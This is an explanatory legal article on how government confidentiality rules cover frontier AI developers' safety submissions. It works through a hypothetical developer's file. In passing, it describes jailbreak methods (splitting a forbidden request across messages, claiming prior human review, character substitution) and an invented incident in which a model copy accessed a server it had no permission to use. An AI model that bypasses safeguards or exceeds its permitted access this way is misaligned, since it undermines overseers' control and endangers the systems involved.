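# Government confidentiality duties for AI developers' safety submissions

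## What developers submit to governments and what confidentiality means

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies hold most of the available information about their models' risks, so governments ask for it and, in some places, require it. Developers submit incident reports, risk assessments and test results, and sometimes let officials use a model before its public release. A safety submission is any information or model access that a developer gives a government to help it judge risk.

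Much of this material is sensitive because a rival could copy parts of it and a criminal could use others. Governments keep it secret through duties on officials, exemptions from freedom-of-information laws, confidentiality labels and criminal penalties. But the public has an interest in what the submissions show. A safety finding is a conclusion about a model's risks or safeguards that a government draws from submissions or from its own tests, for instance that a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The wording of a confidentiality rule often determines whether it protects only the submission or also keeps the finding secret.

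### Three routes to the government

Some submissions are compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the model-testing organization METR, it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training). Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have stricter duties. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include death or injury from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer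 must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers above the revenue threshold must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for an incident report.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. Its safety requirements apply to companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Most of the big developers have signed a Code of Practice that spells out how to comply. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way. According to Kodama and Chen's summary of the code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity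 breach (including theft of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

A report due in two or five days is sensitive because it reaches the regulator while the developer is still working out what happened, and quite possibly before anyone has fixed the vulnerability. The later report gives the root cause and chain of events, which makes it more useful to both the regulator and an attacker. California's quarterly summaries are sensitive because they may describe what a company does with models it has not announced. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage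 catastrophic risk, but their incident reports may go only to the state.

Voluntary testing lets a government try out a model, which written submissions do not. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, does this testing. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to unreleased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes supply a version with reduced safeguards so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. Such a version is among the most sensitive submissions, because anyone who obtained it would have those capabilities without the protections. The test results are sensitive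 too. In its earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get past safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses.

CAISI has no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, although a June 2026 White House executive order also asks for early access to models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models with developers' cooperation and has no statutory power to demand them. A developer that dislikes how either body treats its material can decline to hand over its next model. A promise of confidentiality therefore probably matters more in these arrangements than under SB 53, which penalizes large developers up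 to $1 million for failing to report an incident.

Outside audits are the least settled of the routes. Early versions of SB 53 would have required an independent auditor to check each large developer every year from 2030 and send a summary to the state's Attorney General. The official digest of the enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), does not include this requirement. The idea has since come back at the federal level.

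The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require frontier developers to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the larger ones to undergo outside audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

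As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own published frameworks. The auditor's report would describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. A separate clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version, so it is not obvious which copy of an audit report the Under Secretary's agency would hold.

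For developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, the bill adds a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is harder than judging whether the company followed its own plan. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the report before the agency read it. Such a report gathers a company's failings in one place. Disclosing some of them would help an attacker, while disclosing others, such as a safety team's lack of authority to delay a launch, would mostly make the company look bad.

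The bill could also change what the states receive. As introduced, it would bar them from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in incident reporting, auditing and risk transparency. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. The revised version that Trahan summarized on November 19 would let more protective state laws survive, but its full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

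### Reasons for secrecy and kinds of secret

"Confidential" covers several concerns, including commercial harm. If a rival reads how a developer cut its training costs by a third, the rival gets for free what the developer paid to learn. The developer bears that loss and can waive the protection.

Security harm mostly falls on other people. A working description of how to defeat a model's filters helps whoever wants to misuse the model, and the developer's consent to publication does nothing to make publication safer. This sort of danger may expire, since a description of a flaw loses much of its use once the developer has fixed the flaw. (Not all of its use, if the same trick works on another company's model.)

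Companies may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment. If customers learn that a model did badly on a safety test, the company may lose sales, which it can easily present as commercial harm. But it loses those sales because customers have learned something true about the product, whereas in the training-cost example it loses them because a competitor has acquired a technique. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask who would use the information and how. The risk that a rival would use it to build a better model, or an attacker to break into one, is a reason for secrecy, while the possibility that a customer would decide not to buy is closer to a reason for publication.

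The House bill's list of permitted redactions roughly follows this line. A developer may redact text to protect a trade secret, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. However, "risk-prevention mechanisms" is a loose phrase, and a company could try to use it to redact the fact that a safeguard does not work.

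Three categories of protected information recur in the statutes. The first is the trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A method for cleaning training data could qualify if rivals do not know it and the company restricts who can see it, but not if the company has described it at a conference.

Confidential business information is a broader category of commercially sensitive material than trade secrets, and its scope varies by statute. The terms of a customer contract or a planned launch date might qualify without being trade secrets. The distinction matters in the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer impose confidentiality requirements on its auditor to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information" but mentions only trade secrets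 in its redaction clause. A developer could therefore require its auditor to keep a launch date confidential but have trouble justifying the redaction of that date from the published report. The bill's definitions section defines neither term, which leaves much of their interpretation to regulators and courts.

Information becomes classified when an authorized government official decides that its release would damage national security, whereas trade secret status depends on the information's market value and how its owner treats it. A developer therefore cannot classify its own documents. In the United States, the president sets the classification rules by executive order. The three levels are confidential, secret and top secret, so "confidential" on a government document can mean something different from "confidential" on a company's. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in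 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to prevent embarrassment. Classified information may also contain no trade secrets. For example, a government laboratory's measurement of how well a model answers questions about pathogens might be classified even though it reveals no trade secret.

### Three legal questions

Whatever kind of secret is at stake, people who ask whether a submission is "protected" may be asking about any of three things.

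A secrecy duty is a legal rule that forbids an official or other individual who receives information to disclose it. An official who breaks it can be dismissed or, under some statutes, prosecuted. Secrecy duties usually have gateways, which are listed exceptions that permit disclosure to a named recipient or for a named purpose. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, and it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive them.

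Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a journalist or a competitor, may request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The states have their own versions. A disclosure exemption lets the government refuse such a request but does not by itself forbid release. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from the California Public Records Act, according to the digest on CalMatters. A reporter who asks the Office of Emergency Services for an incident report therefore has no right to it under that act. Whether the office could release the report voluntarily depends on whether some other rule forbids it.

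An agency with the legal power to publish may release a developer's submission on its own initiative unless a secrecy duty forbids it and no exception applies. One exception is a public-interest override, a rule that allows or requires disclosure of protected information when the public's need for it is great enough. A legislature can also order publication in a limited form. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to send Congress and the President an annual report on critical safety incidents from 2028. The report would anonymize and aggregate the information and omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Readers might learn how many models developers had lost control of in a year, but not which developers were involved.

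An agency that refuses a request because the information is "exempt from disclosure" is saying only that it doesn't have to release the information on request. Unless a secrecy duty also applies, the agency is choosing to stay silent and could issue a public warning the next day. If one does apply, officials may have no lawful way to warn people, even if they badly want to.

### An invented submission

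To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a frontier developer called Northmoor is six weeks from releasing a new model and sends a government agency a file with four items.

Item A describes a weakness in the safeguards. Northmoor's testers found that a user who spreads a forbidden request over several innocent-looking messages can often get an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. The file gives the working sequence of messages. Northmoor has not yet fixed the problem.

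Item B covers which data the company used to train the model and in what order, how it tuned the model afterward, and the total computing power it used, 4 × 10^26 operations.

Item C is a test result. The model completed 31 percent of a set of simulated network break-ins without human help. Northmoor's own framework treats a model as dangerous if it can complete more than 20 percent.

Item D describes an incident on March 3, when a copy of the model working on an engineering task inside the company gained access to a server it had no permission to use. Staff noticed after nine hours and shut the copy down. They found no damage outside the company.

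Northmoor has marked every page of the file "confidential". The agency would like to tell the public something before the release date, so it must assess each of the four items separately.

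## Duties of secrecy on officials and other recipients

Before the agency publishes anything from Northmoor's file, its lawyers have to work out whether a secrecy duty applies. That depends on whom the legislation binds, what information it covers, how long the duty lasts and which gateways allow disclosure. Northmoor's own "confidential" marking on every page does not settle the question.

A statute might forbid "officers and employees" of the agency to disclose what companies tell them. It would not bind the university researcher whom the agency hired for two weeks to test Northmoor's model, or an official at a second agency that received a copy of the file. A statute that bound everyone but covered only trade secrets would protect item B, the training recipe, but probably not the March 3 incident in item D, since a rival could not build anything with it. A duty may end when an official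 leaves the job or when the information becomes public, or it may never end. A duty without gateways would stop the agency from sending item A, the working attack on the model's safeguards, to the officials who protect hospital networks.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 is the AI Act's general confidentiality rule. *Article 78 Confidentiality*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, reproduces the text the EU adopted in 2024. Paragraph 1 binds the European Commission (whose AI Office supervises frontier models), national market surveillance authorities, and "notified bodies" (organizations that governments authorize to check high-risk products). It also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation", which is broad enough to include an outside expert whom the Commission hires to test a model.

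These recipients must respect the confidentiality of the information and data they obtain in their work, so as to protect five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
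- information classified under EU or national law

Only the commercial interests belong mainly to the developer, so Northmoor's consent alone would not free the Commission to publish item A.

The paragraph covers information that authorities "obtained", which probably includes their own test results as well as developers' submissions. Suppose the Commission tests Northmoor's model and finds that it completes 29 percent of the simulated break-ins, against 31 percent in Northmoor's file. Both figures are data that the Commission obtained in carrying out its tasks. The Commission must handle them "in such a manner as to protect" the listed interests, but this duty does not ban all mention of them. Stating that the model exceeded Northmoor's own danger threshold, for example, would not reveal source code or an attack method. Northmoor could reply that the list is open-ended and that its reputation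 deserves protection too. That argument looks weak, but a cautious official might not want to be the first to test it.

The protection for trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The EU wrote those exceptions for lawsuits over trade secrets, so it is unclear how far a regulator could rely on them when publishing information.

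Paragraph 2 limits what authorities could leak by limiting what they may collect. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. To investigate item D, in which a copy of the model got into a server without permission, the Commission would need access logs and a timeline. It would find it harder to justify requesting the order in which Northmoor fed data to the model during training. A developer can therefore resist an overbroad request before any question of publication arises.

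Paragraph 2 also requires authorities to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion protects Northmoor if someone later breaks into the regulator's systems. But if the Commission deletes the test logs in 2027 and somebody challenges its published conclusion in 2029, it may be unable to show how it reached that conclusion. The deletion rule applies in accordance with other EU and national law, so rules on official records might require the Commission to keep some of the material longer.

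Under paragraph 3, anyone who wants to disclose information that national authorities have exchanged in confidence with each other or with the Commission must first consult the authority that supplied it and the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the AI system. This duty applies only to high-risk biometric, policing and migration systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only if disclosure would jeopardize public and national security interests. Where such an authority developed the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Paragraph 3 creates no general right to be consulted, so it would not entitle Northmoor to a hearing before the Commission passed its incident report to the French government.

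The most important gateway for public safety is in paragraph 4. Under paragraph 4, the preceding paragraphs do not affect authorities' rights and obligations on exchanging information and on "the dissemination of warnings", or anyone's duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. However, it only preserves existing powers to warn. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, national authorities can require a company to recall a dangerous product and alert the public. For frontier models, the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the articles on those powers appear to contain no express power to warn the public. The Commission would have to base a warning on its more general powers, and Northmoor's lawyers would probably argue that these were not enough.

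Finally, paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The sharing must be necessary, comply with international and trade agreements, and rest on an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the American testing center, are the obvious partners for technical work, but neither is a regulator. It is therefore unclear whether they count as "regulatory authorities", and so whether the Commission could use paragraph 5 to send them Northmoor's unfixed attack.

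### When Article 78 began to apply, and Article 339 of the treaty

Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025. Point (b) of Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces in its original form, lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from that date, ahead of the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026. At least one widely used website mistakenly gives the general date for Article 78. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps the 2025 date for Article 78.

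The extra year matters because the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models, until August 2, 2026. Article 78 already protected anything a developer gave the AI Office voluntarily in the meantime. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and information under Article 91. A developer that ignores such a demand, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request and specify the information it wants, so the developer can check the request against the "strictly necessary" standard.

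Commission staff also have an older duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids members of the EU's institutions and committees, and its officials and other servants, from disclosing information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy". This includes information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after a person leaves the job, which fills a gap in Article 78, which has no express rule on duration. An engineer who left the AI Office for one of Northmoor's rivals could not lawfully disclose Northmoor's training recipe to the new employer.

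However, Article 339 covers fewer people than Article 78, as it does not mention national officials or outside contractors. It also does not define professional secrecy, so the EU courts have had to work out which parts of a regulator's file qualify. Staff rules and national law set the penalties for an official who breaks either article.

### The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule

The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, has no general secrecy duty comparable to Article 78. In the U.S. House of Representatives text as introduced, section 4(g)(3) would require the Under Secretary to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to certain reports to personnel with a specific need to know. The Under Secretary would also have to protect the reports from unauthorized access. This is a rule about who may open the file. It does not expressly forbid a person with a legitimate need to know from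 repeating the contents, and it has no time limit and no penalty. (Federal criminal law on trade secrets would still apply to federal staff.)

The rule covers incident reports, whether they come from a developer or a member of the public, and developers' regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. It does not cover the unredacted copies that developers would have to send whenever they redact a publication, although those copies contain the passages that the developers thought too sensitive to publish. It also leaves out certain reports on models that a developer first deploys under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer could postpone publishing such a report but would have to give it to the Under Secretary by the time of that deployment. The Under Secretary could probably close these gaps by regulation, but the bill requires regulations on protecting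 trade secrets only for the verification organizations' reports.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and risk summaries, as well as the verification organizations' reports on the largest developers. Regulations could provide for secure transmission, but the need-to-know rule binds the Under Secretary, so it no longer clearly applies once a state office receives a report. State law would determine who in the attorney general's office could read the report and whether a journalist could request it. If twenty states opted in, Northmoor's incident report would be subject to federal rules and those of twenty states, and a leak from any one office would expose it.

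A state attorney general who opted in could use the information the state receives to sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Complaints filed in court are normally public, and the bill does not specify how much of a confidential report an attorney general could quote in one. The bill is also unclear about which version of a verification report the states would get. Section 5(k) would let the states receive the reports that verification organizations submit to the Under Secretary, while section 5(j) would have the developer send them a redacted copy. Section 5(n) guarantees access to the unredacted report only to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General.

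### Secrecy terms for auditors and emergency orders

The bill would let a large developer set the secrecy duties of its private auditor, who also receives sensitive material. Under section 4(c)(1), the developer could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, require the auditor to work on its premises, and impose confidentiality requirements. It could do so to protect its commercial information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The auditor would be entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but no clause requires the restrictions to be reasonable. An auditor who could read 400 pages of test logs but not take notes would find it hard to write a precise report.

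The bill treats the verification organizations better. A developer's restrictions on them would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The organization's report would also have to describe any material limitation on its access, so the Under Secretary would at least learn about a ban on taking notes. Subcontractors would have the same confidentiality obligations as the organization that hired them.

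Verification organizations would also have disclosure gateways. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and it could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general. No such clause covers the ordinary auditor, whose report goes to the developer. If an auditor found item D in Northmoor's logs and learned that Northmoor had never reported it, a broad confidentiality agreement might deter the auditor from telling the agency. The auditor could perhaps use the bill's reporting channel for members of the public, or argue that no court would enforce the agreement here. A one-sentence gateway allowing auditors to report to the agency would make that argument unnecessary.

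The bill's closing sections add no general secrecy duty. Section 9 deals with state laws. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, explaining any necessary redactions, but would not have to publish provisional orders, which can last up to 45 days. Section 8 would therefore allow the government to hold up Northmoor's launch for six weeks without telling the public why, although it would not forbid an announcement. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of either type of order within three days, unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if needed.

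A developer that challenged a provisional order at a hearing could see all the information the Secretary had relied on. That is fair to the developer, but the clause has no exception for classified material or another company's secrets. If the Secretary had relied partly on a rival's report that the same attack worked on the rival's model, Northmoor could apparently demand to read that report.

### Duties that rest on agreements

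No AI statute underlies American and British testing of unreleased models, so secrecy depends largely on the parties' agreements. Little is publicly known about the terms. The American arrangements began in 2024, when CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These provided for access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The parties have since updated the memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions and may not be enforceable in court, so a developer whose material leaked might have no claim for breach of it.

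CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements, includes no confidentiality terms. It does indicate that people from several agencies might see the material, since evaluators "from across government" may take part and an interagency task force of national security experts regularly gives feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where the rules on classified information apply to everyone present, regardless of the agreement's terms. The government could then withhold a result that the developer would be willing to publish.

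Federal law does attach a secrecy duty to one type of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement between a federal laboratory and a company. Under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company under the agreement. It may also keep certain results of the joint research confidential for up to five years, and these could include safety findings. However, NIST's announcement refers only to "agreements", so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the testing arrangements has this protection.

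The people who see the material may also change after a developer signs. The Commerce Department's center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News in November 2026, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such reporting need not involve any developer's documents. But a statute that listed the permitted recipients would settle whether White House staff could read Northmoor's test results, whereas outsiders cannot check this if the agreement is unpublished.

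In practice, developers have published some of the details themselves. NIST (2025) referred readers in September to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements that followed joint testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The agreements may have given the companies control over publication, or the testers may have left it to them as a courtesy; the public evidence fits both explanations.

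The British agreements are no easier to examine. Alder reported for FedScoop in 2024 that the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart, under an agreement between the two institutes. So a gateway to a foreign government existed in practice, whatever its exact terms. Even without a contract, English law also forbids a person to misuse information received in circumstances that imply an obligation of confidence. Courts recognize a public-interest defense, but they apply it case by case once someone has sued, so it gives little certainty to an official who must decide quickly whether to warn hospitals.

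Developers can also rely less on promises of secrecy if evaluators see less confidential information. In March 2026 the American center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If evaluators can run a test and see only the score, they have no training data to leak, but somebody must still decide who may publish the score.

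### The UK financial services model

Financial regulators have handled company secrets for much longer than AI testers have. The secrecy duty in the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (*Part XXIII Public Record, Disclosure of Information and Co-operation*) specifies most of what the AI agreements leave open. Section 348 forbids a "primary recipient" to disclose confidential information without consent. Primary recipients include the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Secretary of State, their current and former employees, their contractors, and the auditors and experts they instruct. The duty also binds anyone who obtains the information from a primary recipient, directly or indirectly.

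Information is confidential under section 348 if it relates to the business or other affairs of any person and the primary recipient received it for the purposes of certain regulatory functions. It does not matter whether the company volunteered the information or the regulator demanded it, whether it has commercial value, or whether it is labelled confidential. If the same wording applied to AI, it would cover the embarrassing incident in item D as fully as the recipe in item B, even if Northmoor marked neither as confidential.

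The duty has no time limit. It ends when the information lawfully becomes public, so a colleague's leak does not free an official to disclose it. Otherwise, disclosure requires the consent of the person who supplied the information and, if different, the person it concerns. If Northmoor's file criticized the security of its cloud provider, the regulator would need consent from both Northmoor and the provider to publish that passage. The section also lets regulators publish a summary or collection of information if nobody can work out anything about a particular person from it.

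Under the gateways in section 349, a disclosure must help someone carry out a public function, and Treasury regulations must permit it. The regulations can let a regulator disclose information to anyone if that helps the regulator do its own job, or to listed bodies if that helps them do theirs. They can also permit disclosure for listed legal proceedings, and let the FCA pass information to the Treasury or the Secretary of State "for any purpose". The Treasury may attach conditions and restrict how recipients use the information. Public functions include similar functions of foreign bodies, so the regulations can also permit disclosure abroad.

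Suppose an AI regulator with these rules wanted to send item A to the National Cyber Security Centre, the British body that helps defend networks. If the regulations listed the centre, an official could check the gateway's conditions and send the file the same day. Without a gateway or consent, sending it would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

The word "received" in section 348 leaves some room to publish safety findings. If the agency tested Northmoor's model itself, it would have produced the resulting score of 29 percent rather than received it. Publishing the score would be risky only if it revealed something Northmoor had supplied. Even in finance, it has taken litigation to clarify the section's scope. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, refused a request for information and took the dispute to the High Court. Allen & Overy called the judgment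 useful in clarifying the confidentiality provisions.

Lawmakers could borrow these rules with little drafting. Better Regulation's *Regulation 43 Disclosure of information* reproduces a clause from the UK's 2008 regulations on covered bonds, which are bonds backed by a pool of loans. In one sentence, the clause applies sections 348 and 349, and the related criminal offense, to information disclosed under the bond rules. A similar sentence in an AI statute would give testers and developers a known body of law, but it would not be enough by itself.

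AI testers are given access to a model and then produce much of the sensitive information themselves. A working attack that a government tester discovers is as dangerous as one that Northmoor reports, but the tester did not "receive" it from anyone. The statute would therefore have to cover what testers observe and state separately which conclusions the agency may publish. It would also have to limit the effect of consent, because under section 348 Northmoor's permission would be enough to allow the release of item A.

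The exception for anonymous summaries would help less than it does in finance, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas the FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms. An announcement that "one developer" was about to release a model above its own danger threshold would identify Northmoor to anyone who follows the industry. An AI statute would therefore need a gateway for warnings that name the company. Parliament would have to decide who may authorize such a warning, how much notice the developer gets, and whether the developer can object to the conclusion or only to sensitive details. If developers could object to the conclusion, they could use a right meant to protect their secrets to delay the warning until after the launch.

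The gateways would also need to cover disclosure to private companies. Another developer whose system has the same weakness performs no public function, so under the financial model the agency could inform it only by showing that this helped the agency do its own job. A clear permission to alert affected developers, cloud companies and hospitals would be safer for the official who has to decide. The statute should also specify whether an intelligence agency that receives details of an attack that still works may use it or must help fix the weakness.

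An AI statute could also set different time limits for different items. Secrecy for item A might end 90 days after Northmoor confirms a fix, unless the same attack still works on another company's model. The training recipe in item B could stay valuable to rivals for years, and the agency has little reason to ever publish it.

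## Exemptions from freedom-of-information laws

A disclosure exemption is weaker than a secrecy duty because it leaves the agency free to publish. In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the US Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions limit an agency's obligation to disclose but do not forbid disclosure.

A requester can challenge an agency's use of an exemption in court, where the agency has to justify what it withheld. The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

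### How a request proceeds

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and Northmoor has reported its March 3 incident, in which a copy of its model got into a server without permission, to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 4(g) of the U.S. House text, the report includes the date, the reason the incident counts as critical, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. A reporter hears a rumor about the incident.

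She writes to the Commerce Department asking for any incident report that Northmoor filed in March, and she does not have to give a reason. The department has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances, although agencies often miss these deadlines. Staff search for the report and find it. (Occasionally an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists, which it may do if the answer would itself reveal exempt information.)

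A FOIA officer then reads the report to see which exemptions apply. If the officer thinks the department may have to release commercial information that Northmoor regards as confidential, the department must normally notify the company and give it time to object. President Reagan imposed this requirement in Executive Order 12600 in 1987. Northmoor's lawyers might reply that the report names a supplier, describes the company's internal monitoring and would alarm customers. The officer must consider these objections but can reject them. If the department still decides to release the material, it must explain why and tell Northmoor the release date in advance.

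The officer might release the date and a two-sentence description of the incident while blacking out the supplier's name and the monitoring methods. The reporter can appeal within the department and then sue in a federal district court, where the judge considers the matter afresh and the department bears the burden of proof. Northmoor can also sue to prevent the release.

### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

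Northmoor would rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person (which includes a company).

For decades, most courts held that information a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food-stamp payments. The lower courts ordered release because they found no substantial competitive harm, and a grocery trade group appealed.

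The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices who disagreed, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

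This change matters most for embarrassing information. Under the old test, Northmoor would have had to show how a rival could use the fact that one of its models got into a server. It can now point out that it never discusses such incidents publicly and that the bill lets developers submit their reports "confidentially". A company that has always concealed its incidents therefore has a better claim to conceal the next one than a company that has disclosed some.

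Requesters still have some arguments after Argus Leader. In 2016 Congress amended FOIA so that an agency may generally withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In Seife v. FDA (2022), which concerned clinical trial records, the federal appeals court in New York held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the submitter's commercial or financial ones. So at least that court again requires some showing of harm, though a weaker one than before 2019.

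The information must also be commercial. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, once accepted that safety reports from nuclear power plants met this requirement. But in a 2023 case about the suppliers of execution drugs, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice, the same court held that information is not commercial merely because disclosing it would hurt a business. The reporter could argue that Northmoor's incident is a fact about public safety that is also bad for business. Northmoor would reply that the model was doing the company's engineering work at the time. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

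Under the Justice Department's guidance after Argus Leader, information is generally not confidential if the agency indicated, when it received the information, that it would disclose it. The Under Secretary could therefore state on the reporting form that the agency will publish the date, type and severity of each incident. Northmoor could still claim confidentiality for its monitoring methods, but it would have trouble claiming it expected the government to keep the date secret.

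### Findings the government makes itself

Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", and courts do not count a federal agency as a person for this purpose. The exemption would therefore protect the government's own score for Northmoor's model only to the extent that releasing the score would reveal information Northmoor had supplied. Exemption 5 might protect the testers' drafts and internal advice, but generally not a conclusion the agency had adopted as final.

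This distinction favors publishing safety findings, but it can also leave dangerous information unprotected. If the testers discover item A, the working attack, before Northmoor does, Exemption 4 probably does not apply, however dangerous the attack is. Agencies used to withhold some security-sensitive material under Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011), a case about maps of explosives stored at a naval base. The government could classify the attack if its release would damage national security. It might also be able to use the exemption for law enforcement records, or the Stevenson-Wydler Act's five-year protection for joint research if the testing agreement is of the right type. Otherwise it might have no good ground for withholding an attack that still works.

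The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations are private bodies, so the government obtains their reports "from a person". A private verifier's finding that Northmoor's safeguards are inadequate could therefore get more protection under Exemption 4 than the same finding by a government laboratory.

### Chrysler v. Brown and suits to stop a release

In a reverse-FOIA suit, a company sues to stop an agency from releasing the company's information. Chrysler v. Brown was such a suit. As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to give the government reports on its affirmative action in employment. It sued after outsiders requested the reports and the government decided to release them.

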